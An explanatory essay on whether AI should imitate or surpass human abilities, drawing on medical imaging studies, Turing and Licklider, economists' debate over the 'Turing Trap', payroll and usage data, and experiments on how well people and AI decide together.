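# Should AI complement human abilities or exceed them in specific tasks?

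## What it means to complement or to exceed human ability

Developers can build artificial intelligence to do what people already do, or to do particular things that people cannot. They often make this choice without discussing it, when they decide what a system should learn from and how to grade it. In medical imaging, for example, a program trained on radiologists' past reports learns to read a scan roughly as a radiologist would, and its developers measure success by how well it agrees with radiologists. A program trained on patients' later outcomes may pick up signs that the radiologists missed.

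REDMOD, a program from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, was trained on patient outcomes. Its developers gathered CT scans that radiologists had cleared from 219 people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*. They trained the program on 156 of these patients and tested it on the other 63, including healthy people in both groups, as HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reported. REDMOD detected 73% of the cancers, while radiologists detected 39%. It found signs of cancer an average of 475 days before diagnosis. It also raised false alarms. In a separate group of 539 patients, it correctly cleared about 81% of scans.

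Imitation is the easier of the two to build because the data are readily available. According to slides published by the National Academies on a study of knee pain, every hospital's archive holds X-rays with the radiologist's reading, but X-rays with the patient's own account of the pain are much harder to find.

### Ability and role

Human-like AI reproduces what people can do or how they do it. Superhuman AI does better than the best people at a stated task, and the term applies only to that task. What counts as superhuman also depends on how good people are at the task. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to predict whose arthritis would worsen within a year. They described most of their choices as virtually random, and they scored 58 and 60 on a measure where guessing earns 50. A program could beat both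 of them and still predict poorly. REDMOD's developers compared it with a group of radiologists rather than the best ones, so the evidence doesn't quite support calling it superhuman.

How capable a machine is and what it leaves people to do are separate questions. Automation means a machine does a task in a person's place, while augmentation means it lets a person do more or do something new. Economists also say that a machine complements people if it raises the value of what they contribute, and substitutes for them if it lowers that value. Automation doesn't always substitute for people. For example, software that plots a scientist's graphs automates the plotting but complements the scientist, who still has to know what to plot.

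A program about as good as people can take any of these roles. *Imaging and Non-Imaging Approaches for the Diagnosis and Monitoring of Necrotizing Enterocolitis* describes a program, trained by Weller and colleagues, that spotted gas in the bowel wall on newborns' X-rays, a sign of a dangerous gut disease, about as well as senior surgical residents. A hospital could use the same program to read the X-rays instead of the residents or to check their readings. A program that matches experts can also offer something new when it is used where their skill was not available before. *A radiographic artificial intelligence tool to identify candidates suitable for partial knee* describes an algorithm, intended for family doctors, that replicates expert surgeons' choice of patients for a partial knee replacement.

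Machines that perform worse than people can still replace them, help them, or do work that would otherwise go undone. Telephone menus replaced receptionists who handled callers better. A spelling checker helps writers even though it is less capable with prose than they are. Rough machine translation lets people read foreign web pages that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

A machine that exceeds human ability can replace people, assist them or do a new job. Electronic computers took over calculations that clerks, also called computers, had done by hand. Some brain tumours light up on an MRI scan after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent that not every patient can safely have. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, trained a program to predict from a scan taken without the injection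 whether a tumour would light up, and it did better than a panel of 11 radiologists. They propose using it as an aid to flag patients who need the injection, but do not think it is good enough to replace contrast scans. The Mayo Clinic designed REDMOD to do a new job: looking for an unsuspected cancer in scans that patients have already had for other reasons.

### Two meanings of "human-aligned"

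Writers on AI use "human-aligned" in two senses. It can mean AI trained to act or judge as people would, for which "behaviourally aligned" is the clearer term, or AI that shares or serves human values and so does what people want done. The two senses conflict where people do a task badly, because AI that acts as they would does not do the task as they want it done.

In the knee study, Black patients in the American data reported more knee pain than other patients, and the standard X-ray grade of arthritis explained only 9% of the gap. A program trained on the patients' own reports of pain explained 43%, according to the slides from the National Academies. A program trained to reproduce the standard grade would have agreed with the radiologists, and so been well aligned in the first sense, but it would have missed what they missed and been of little help to the patients. However, a program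 may also depart from human judgement because it is wrong.

The older and more famous standard is likeness to humans. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players, one of them a machine. He assumed that the machine's best strategy was to answer as a man would. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621, which is wrong by 100. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine may play the game better by being slow and fallible at arithmetic, which would make it useless to anyone who wanted the sum. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a man does. He called this objection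 "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could still play the game satisfactorily.

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted to pair people with machines because the two were different. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting. He proposed that machines do this work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He distinguished this partnership from systems in which the remaining human operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate. He expected computers to have a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which REDMOD now contradicts. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, conceding that machines might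 eventually outdo the brain at most things. He estimated that it would be fruitful for 15 years, though he said the figure "may be 10 or 500".

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. He imagined an architect who does the designing while a computer "clerk" draws the building site on a screen and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a lasting disagreement over whether AI should be a colleague or a tool back to Engelbart and Licklider. Tong's reading makes Licklider's computer a "co-equal" partner, a larger role than Licklider gave it. Tong also cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's point that automation and human control are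 separate scales, so a design can be high on both. For example, a digital camera sets its own exposure and steadies the image, while the photographer still decides on the picture.

### When errors overlap

Licklider expected value from dissimilarity, and simple arithmetic shows how much there can be. Suppose a doctor and an AI judge the same 1,000 scans. The doctor misjudges 100 and the AI 80, so that alone they score 900 and 920. What they could score together depends on how many scans both get wrong. If that number is 30, at least one of them is right on the other 970, and a rule that always picked the right one of their two answers would score 970. If all 80 of the AI's errors are also the doctor's, the doctor has nothing to correct, and no such rule can beat 920. (Were the errors unrelated, one would expect about 8 scans to defeat both, so even 30 means a good deal of shared error.)

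If the doctor now sees the AI's answers and the two together score 910, that is 10 scans better than the doctor alone. Synergy means doing better than the better of the two alone, which would take a score of at least 921. The doctor has improved, but the hospital would still have done better to use the AI by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports this pattern as the average result of experiments. The pair could also expect to score 910 by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed, because this would on average give a score halfway between their separate ones.

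Terminology varies, which causes confusion. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the gain over the person alone "augmentation" and use "complementarity" to mean synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) also use "complementarity" to mean synergy in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Neither paper uses the word in the economists' sense, which concerns the value of a person's work.

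The brain-scan study supplies real counts of the same kind, with the radiologists' majority vote in the doctor's place.

| | Example, 30 shared errors | Example, 80 shared errors | Ruffle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 850 | 900 | 390 |
| Only the AI right | 70 | 20 | 109 |
| Only the doctor(s) right | 50 | 0 | 34 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 80 | 31 |
| Doctor(s) alone | 900 | 900 | 424 |
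| AI alone | 920 | 920 | 499 |
| Perfect choice between the two | 970 | 920 | 533 |
| All scans | 1,000 | 1,000 | 564 |

A person who always picked the right side when the program and the radiologists disagreed would have got 34 more brain scans right than the program did. Nobody in the study tried this, and it would have been hard to beat the program even by a single scan, since that required picking the right side in more than 109 of the 143 disagreements. In the invented example with 30 shared errors, the threshold is more than 70 of 120. The comparison also favours the program, which had learned from thousands of labelled scans, while the radiologists had no patient histories and were doing a task they had not been trained for.

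*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. Synergy depends on whether the person or the machine can identify and correct the other's errors, case by case. Knowing which of them is more accurate overall is generally not enough. In the example, someone who knew only the totals, 900 and 920, could do no better than follow the AI every time.

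People also misuse the advice they get. A doctor may treat the AI's reading as an independent second opinion when both rest on the same blood test, and count the test twice. Amin and colleagues model this mistake and find that when the doctor and the AI have mostly different information, the assisted doctor does better than either alone until the AI becomes very strong. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the doctor worse. With a large overlap, the assisted doctor is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. In their model, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option at any degree of overlap, unless people get better at using its advice.

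All this counts against human-like AI as a partner, at least for judgements of this kind. A program that has learned to reproduce doctors' judgements will tend to reproduce their mistakes, so neither can correct the other. But AI that makes different mistakes may be hard to build. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examined current models on real-world forecasting questions and found that their errors did not naturally have the pattern that collaboration needs. It also tested prompts meant to make the models err where people do not, but these had little effect. The paper suggests that the problem may have to be fixed earlier, in training.

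The arithmetic assumes that the pair must choose between two fixed answers, but Ferrario and colleagues point out that people and machines can also exchange information and reach an answer that neither began with. They add that synergy is a relative measure, so two bad judges can achieve it and still be bad, and that nobody can compute it until the truth is known. Until then, a doctor reading a scan does not know which row of the table it belongs to.

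### What depends on the choice

Usefulness matters more than whether AI matches or exceeds people. Human-like AI can make a scarce skill cheap and plentiful, as with the knee surgeons' judgement, but a program that learns only from people's decisions is unlikely to become much better than they are. One way past that limit is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, without human examples. But outperforming people on a test doesn't show that anyone benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review from October 2026, describes programs that beat radiologists at finding the disease on scans, but found no imaging study showing that their use had lengthened lives.

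People's livelihoods and bargaining power are also at stake. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that machines built to imitate workers weaken both. But such machines are easier to check. If a program reads scans the way a radiologist does, a radiologist can check its work by looking at the scan. When REDMOD flags a pancreas that looks normal, a second look may not show whether the program is right, and the doctor has to order more tests, wait, or trust the program's record.

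AI abilities that people lack can also enable harm that people could not otherwise do. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can both protect and harm. For example, a program that finds software flaws every human reviewer has missed is as useful to someone who wants to break in as to someone who wants to fix the flaws.

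## The economic argument against imitating people

An employer who can buy a machine that does a worker's job has less reason to meet the worker's demands. Brynjolfsson (2022) bases his case against human-like AI on this point in *The Turing Trap*, named after Turing's imitation game. He argues that developers, firms and governments put too much effort into copying people and too little into giving them new abilities. He does not oppose automation, which raises productivity and takes over dangerous and dull work.

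According to this argument, a machine that copies a skill lowers the wages of everyone who sells that skill, because it competes with them, and more of the income goes to the machine's owner. If a machine instead lets people do something new, their work becomes more valuable because the owner still needs them. For example, an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

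The argument also concerns bargaining power. Much of the knowledge a business needs has always been in its employees' heads, where no manager could know all of it and no owner could buy it outright. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, under which whoever controls an indispensable asset can command income and a voice in decisions. Once that knowledge is in software, a firm can own it, copy it and concentrate it. The MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) add in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that firms increasingly train AI on their own employees' expert work, though few employees would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them.

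This is a trap because the losers cannot get out. A government could tax the owners and share the proceeds, but people who lived on those payments would contribute nothing the owners needed and could not stop the owners from cutting them off. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed compensating the workers it hurt, but the winners gained power and did not provide the compensation.

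This last step is the weakest. Retired people contribute no labour either, yet in many democracies they defend their pensions well by voting. The trap exists only if concentrated wealth also overpowers votes. Brynjolfsson thinks it tends to, but he gives little evidence beyond the trade example.

### Why new abilities may be worth more

Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job the Greeks then had, from herding sheep and making pots to burning incense and chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had all the leisure they wanted, but their medicine would have been no better. He argues that most of the value created since then came from goods and services that not even ancient kings had. New goods also bring new work. About 60% of people now have occupations that did not exist in 1940. Jet engines let each pilot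 carry far more passengers, but air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

The thought experiment's conclusion depends on what the machines copy. If they copy only a fixed list of jobs, Greece makes no further progress. But the Greeks could also invent things, and machines that copied that ability could eventually have discovered antibiotics. The example is therefore a much stronger argument against automating existing tasks one by one than against reproducing human intelligence in general.

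Brynjolfsson also argues that human-like AI can be "more difficult and less valuable" than superhuman AI. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play checkers like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old. Brynjolfsson makes the broader claim that, in many domains, it is easier to build a machine that outdoes everyone at something new than one that matches ordinary people at what they do every day. People evolved over millions of years to comfort a baby or pick the ripest blueberry, but not to search billions of web pages. A machine that can search them is also worth more than one that imitates people, because no amount of hired labour could do the same.

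This can be true of some skills while the earlier point, that imitation is easier to build because the data are at hand, is true of others. Writers, translators and programmers produce text, and language models have learned these skills largely from it. Nobody has left a comparable record of how to pick blueberries. Brynjolfsson's claim has therefore held up better for physical work than for office work, which many of the workers he worries about do.

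### Why automation attracts too much effort

Researchers like to copy human skills because they know a task is possible and useful if someone already does it. Managers like to replace a person with a machine because they can leave the rest of the business unchanged and easily measure the result. Labour is also the largest cost in almost every company's budget.

Governments add to this through taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two firms that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson would tax the two kinds of income equally, or wages more lightly. Acemoglu and colleagues also want to equalise the tax on hiring people and on buying equipment or software. Such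 a reform would help labour against capital, but it would not distinguish machines that automate work from those that augment workers, such as the bulldozer, because both are capital.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe another reason for firms to automate too much. Suppose a worker earns $60 an hour at one firm and could earn $40 elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $50 an hour saves the firm $10, but the economy as a whole loses $10 because it uses $50 of resources to free labour worth $40. The firm profits only because it no longer has to share its earnings with the worker.

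### When automating one task helps other workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply directly in *The Turing Transformation* that a machine can replace one worker's skill and so raise the value of many other workers' skills. An invented example shows how their model works. Finding the fault in a boiler takes half a day and fixing it takes another half, and the customer pays $500 for the repair. Of a town's 1,000 workers, 100 are specialists who can do both jobs and earn up to $500 a day each. The other 900 can fix a fault but cannot find it, so they do other work for $200 a day.

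Now a company sells software that finds the fault, so anyone can spend the whole day fixing boilers. Each worker completes 1.3 repairs rather than 2, because dividing the job between person and software wastes some time. That brings in $650, of which the software costs $195, leaving up to $455 for the worker. A specialist who used to earn $500 loses at least $45, while each of the others gains up to $255. The town's total earnings could rise from $230,000 to $455,000 a day. The software copies a human skill and automates a task, which Brynjolfsson warns against, but it complements nine out of ten workers.

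The result depends on whether other workers are waiting to do the work. If the town had only the 100 specialists, they would lose and nobody would gain. The result also depends on the price of the software. At $450 a day, every worker would be left with $200, so each specialist would lose $300 and the others would gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues concede that AI owners with enough market power might capture the value in this way. The result also depends on the assumption that the town will buy 1,300 repairs a day at the same price per repair as when it bought 100.

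London taxi drivers used to study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, until phones gave everyone the same skill. Agrawal and colleagues report that taxi drivers' wages fell, but that Uber alone had more than ten times as many US drivers as there were professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018 (roughly 200,000). Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the newcomers vastly outnumber the old drivers, but decline to call ride-hailing "pro-worker". They calculate that US taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67% of the average worker's annual income in 2000 and 55% in 2018, though some of that fall may come from people who drive only a few hours a week. The two groups largely agree on what happened but disagree about how much the established drivers' loss should count.

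Acemoglu and colleagues use the term only for technology that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, and most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Unclear |
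| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Unclear |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Yes |

On this view, helping people do their jobs better is not enough to raise their pay. If better tools let electricians finish twice as many jobs but the price per job falls by more than half, they earn less than before.

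In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind the boiler-style model, argues that the definition contradicts itself. He says expertise earns a premium because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads it also makes it less valuable. By that standard, teaching everyone to read was not clearly pro-worker, since it took away the advantage of the few who already could. The contradiction doesn't arise for new tasks, because nobody has the skill yet. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no workers to undercut, but they admit that such tools may be rare. Gans's broader objection is that nobody can reliably predict which type a new tool will be.

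### Automation that falls short

Another objection to copying workers is that a machine built to replace an expert makes a poor assistant if it can't quite do the whole job, as Autor and Manyika (2025) argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI*. It does the easy part without explaining its decisions and leaves the expert to take over when the work gets hard. Autor and Manyika find this fault in a radiology program, but their clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off, as designed. The pilots, who had little recent practice at flying by hand and faced at least 19 warning and caution messages, put a sound aircraft into a fatal stall.

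Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Pilots using the display fly the plane throughout, so they stay in practice and don't have to take over suddenly if the screen fails. Airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since crews may use the two systems in different conditions.

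The argument gives a firm a selfish reason to prefer collaboration, because a tool that helps an expert can be useful while it is still unreliable, whereas one that replaces the expert has to work almost every time. But this reason applies only while the task can't be fully automated. Autor and Manyika point out that nobody needs to collaborate with a lift. They expected AI to remain unready for full automation for most of the next decade, so their advice is temporary and will apply for less time if AI improves faster than they expected.

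### Whether the designer's intention matters

Brynjolfsson wants researchers to replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that exceed what people can do alone. This would help workers only if a designer's aim predicted the effect on them, and the historical cases are mixed. Almon Strowger, a 19th-century undertaker, invented the automatic telephone switch to get rid of operators, and a job that once employed more than 200,000 Americans almost disappeared. But Agrawal and colleagues trace the personal computer to Engelbart's tradition of augmenting human abilities, and argue that computers raised the pay of educated workers while displacing clerks and bookkeepers. The internet, which didn't imitate any particular worker, also mainly helped people who were already well paid.

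The buyer's intention may matter more than the designer's. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work and checks the result, and compare it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same. They approve of the assistant because it is meant to support workers' independence, but they cannot rule out that employers will find it more profitable to use it the way Amazon uses its app.

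These cases were picked to make a point, and someone else could pick others, but they show that a designer can aim at augmentation and still harm workers. Whether copying a skill hurts people depends heavily on who already has the skill, who could use it if it became cheap, and who sets the price.

### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence on jobs. It uses monthly records from the US payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed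 groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of those they had, and total employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

To separate automation from augmentation, the study used records of how people use Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. Greater use of Claude to automate an occupation's tasks was associated with lower employment growth among its young workers, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation. Using Claude as a collaborator had no clear link with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. These results are roughly what Brynjolfsson's theory predicts. But they also count against his emphasis on what researchers aim for, because the study compared different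 uses of the same developer's models.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cut the difference between the most and least exposed groups of young workers from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well left 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for education may overcorrect, since AI may hurt young graduates precisely because it can do what colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. A large government survey showed a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the payroll records. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not could also mislead, because firms choose whether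 to adopt it.

The study found that base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Under a simple version of the Turing Trap, wages would fall too, although wages adjust slowly and base pay excludes bonuses and shares. So far the records fit a narrower worry, that firms are closing off entry to some careers while people already in them keep their jobs and pay.

### How people use AI

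Anthropic (2026) classified 52% of conversations on its Claude website in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in its previous report. By February 2026, augmentation had reached 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, however, Anthropic found in September 2025 that 77% of uses were automation. PPC Land reports that this share later fell sharply, but attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

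These figures describe conversations rather than effects on workers. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns, gets feedback or works through a task in several rounds. A lawyer's ten-round conversation with Claude to refine a contract would count, even if junior colleagues used to write such drafts and the firm no longer hires them. In the economists' terms, Claude would then complement the lawyer and substitute for the juniors.

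In the newest data, people hand over more of the work in some settings. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares ordinary chat with Claude Code, a product built for longer independent tasks. A typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one takes a single human prompt. Among about 9,700 users the company surveyed, those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and those early in their careers were the most worried about losing their jobs. This does not show that delegating protects anyone, because the respondents were all regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, and people with secure positions may feel freer to delegate.

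### If AI exceeds people at most tasks

The case for augmentation depends on people still having something to add. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that AI able to replace all human expertise is a long way off, and that society should prepare for several possible futures. Preparing for several futures is sensible whatever the timing. But their claim about timing rests largely on AI being too unreliable to trust alone, which is less convincing each time users hand over a larger task. In Anthropic's survey, over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

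Suppose a robot in the boiler town could also fix the boilers, for $100 a repair. No customer would pay a person much more than that for the same work. People might still find jobs, since robots could be scarce and owners would use them where the robots earned the most. But the cost of a robot would limit what anyone could charge. Inventing new tasks would not help for long if machines learned them as quickly as people did. Building AI to exceed people in new domains would then still create wealth but no longer protect wages.

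Brynjolfsson's warning about power would matter even more, because most people would then depend on income that others could withhold. His tax reform would do little for people without wages. Owning the machines and having secure political rights would help them more, and workers could win both more easily while employers still needed them. Governments that rely on taxing wages would also have less to distribute, because a firm with no employees, like the one in his example, pays little besides corporate tax.

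## What experiments show when people and AI decide together

Much of the economic case for augmentation assumes that people add something to what an AI could do alone. Experimenters can test this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people using the AI. Most leave out the test of the AI alone, so they can measure how much the AI helped people but can't tell whether people using the AI did better than it would have done without them.

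Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people using AI scored an average of 0.35 lower than the person or the AI working alone, whichever did better.

A meta-analysis like this has to put correct diagnoses, essay grades and minutes taken on one scale. To calculate Hedges' g, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. They then shrink the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate it. If a test has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 means a gain of 5.3 points, enough to lift an average person above about 70% of those working without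 AI. A g of -0.35 means a score 3.5 points below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. These two figures shouldn't be added together, because most of the experiments behind the 0.53 didn't test the AI alone.

### A review carried out by AI agents

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all of the review. They started with 1,759 records and followed citations to reach 15,495, then kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers. They also extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. These agents ran on two OpenAI models, and another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, checked samples of their work.

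Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and the Claude agent checked another 30. The agent agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and the disagreements over full papers arose where it couldn't get the text. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked, which is reassuring, but with a sample that small, almost one paper in ten could still have errors.

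The evidence has larger gaps. The 171 results come from only 54 of the review's 451 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. About 93% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average predicts little about any particular job. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over the person alone, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished. Comparing the pair with the better of the two also makes the standard slightly too high, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scored higher was probably also luckier.

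### People gain most from an AI that outdoes them

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already reported the same pattern. It reviewed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted rather than generated content. People using AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Malone called this "our most surprising finding", according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held even as the technology changed.

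The 2024 results depend heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, using the AI produced synergy: they did better with it than either did alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, people using it did worse than the AI alone (by 0.54) but better than they did by themselves (by 0.74). The 2026 review also found that people gained more when the AI was stronger than they were.

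People can gain a lot from an AI's advice and still score lower than the AI would alone. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90. If the person accepts the AI's answer in a random half of their disagreements, the pair will average 75, which is 15 more than the person alone and 15 less than the AI alone. If the AI scores 70, the pair will average 65, and both differences shrink to 5. A stronger AI therefore increases both the gain and the shortfall, unless the person can tell good advice from bad or always follows the AI.

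When the AI is the stronger partner, the pair beats it if, and only if, more than half of the person's decisions to overrule it are right. Campagner and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree. Suppose that in the example the two disagree on 40 questions, and the AI is right on 35 of them. Someone who overruled it at random would be right one time in eight. The more often the AI is right when they disagree, the better the person must be at recognizing when it is wrong. Four of the seven clinical case studies that Campagner and colleagues examined showed no synergy, and all four failed this test. When the person is the stronger partner, more than half of their decisions to give way to the AI must be right for the pair to do better than the person alone.

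People can over-rely on AI by accepting its advice when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its advice when it is right.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, paid online workers $2 each to judge which of 30 reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine and which were written by people who had never stayed there. The researchers assigned the workers to three groups of about 25. One group had no help, another saw an AI's answer to each review, and the third saw the AI's answers along with warnings on ten of the reviews. Those ten had either fewer than 50 words or more than three exclamation marks, and the AI often got such reviews wrong.

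The AI was a mock-up. The researchers had fixed its answers in advance so that every worker would see the same number of mistakes. They told the workers it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 reviews, or 73%: 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, 2 of the 5 short ones and 1 of the 5 with exclamation marks.

According to the 2024 review, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. The 69% appears to be the score of workers who saw warnings with the AI's answers, because that group beat unaided workers by about 14 points. Workers who saw the answers without warnings did not do significantly better overall than unaided workers.

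The warnings could have made it easy to beat the AI. Each one stated how accurate the AI was on that kind of review. Because every review was either genuine or fake, reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten others would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right, or 87%. But the workers who saw the warnings did no better on those ten reviews than the workers who didn't. They did better on the ordinary ones, where they followed the AI more, perhaps because knowing where it was weak made it seem more dependable elsewhere. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that even when workers knew the AI was probably wrong, they didn't know whether to overrule it.

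A score of 69% means about 21 of 30 reviews correct. If the workers guessed on the ten difficult reviews and got five right, they got about 16 of the 20 ordinary ones right, compared with 19 for the AI. In that case, they scored below the AI mainly because they relied on it too little.

When the researchers ran the same experiment with photographs of birds, people relied too much on the AI. The mock AI often confused two species of woodpecker, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse on those birds than people with no AI. People who saw the warnings scored about 90% overall, better than people alone (81%) or the AI alone (73%). In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI with it. The bird warnings may also have been easier to use, because someone who learns that the AI mixes up two woodpeckers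 can look at the picture again.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still do worse than the AI by counting evidence twice when both of them have used it. Amin and colleagues model this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. For example, a surveyor valuing a house might count recent sales twice if the AI helping with the valuation relies partly on the same sales.

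The model measures the quality of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by its average squared error, so that higher is better. It needs four quantities:

- τ0 is the precision of the starting guess, before anyone looks at the evidence.
- τH is the precision of the surveyor's own evidence.
- τA is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the surveyor already has, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

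The average squared errors of the final estimates are then:

- surveyor alone: 1 / (τ0 + τH)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ0 + τA)
- surveyor using the AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

In the last formula, 1/T is the error that would remain if the two really had separate evidence, and the rest is the error added by the overlap. For example, let τ0 and τH both equal 1 and let λ equal 0.45, in units where a squared error of 1 corresponds to a typical error of £100,000.

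| | AI as precise as the surveyor (τA = 1) | AI twice as precise (τA = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor alone | 0.500 (£71,000) | 0.500 (£71,000) |
| AI alone | 0.500 (£71,000) | 0.333 (£58,000) |
| Surveyor using the AI, ignoring the overlap | 0.433 (£66,000) | 0.363 (£60,000) |
| Surveyor using the AI, allowing for the overlap | 0.420 (£65,000) | 0.331 (£58,000) |

With the weaker AI, the surveyor does better than either could alone. When the AI becomes twice as precise, the surveyor's gain from using it roughly doubles, but the AI alone now does better than the pair. This is the pattern in the experiments. In the bottom row, even a surveyor who allowed perfectly for the overlap could hardly improve on the stronger AI. The model assumes that the surveyor already knows a fixed share of whatever the AI learns, so the stronger AI has 90% of the surveyor's evidence and much that the surveyor lacks.

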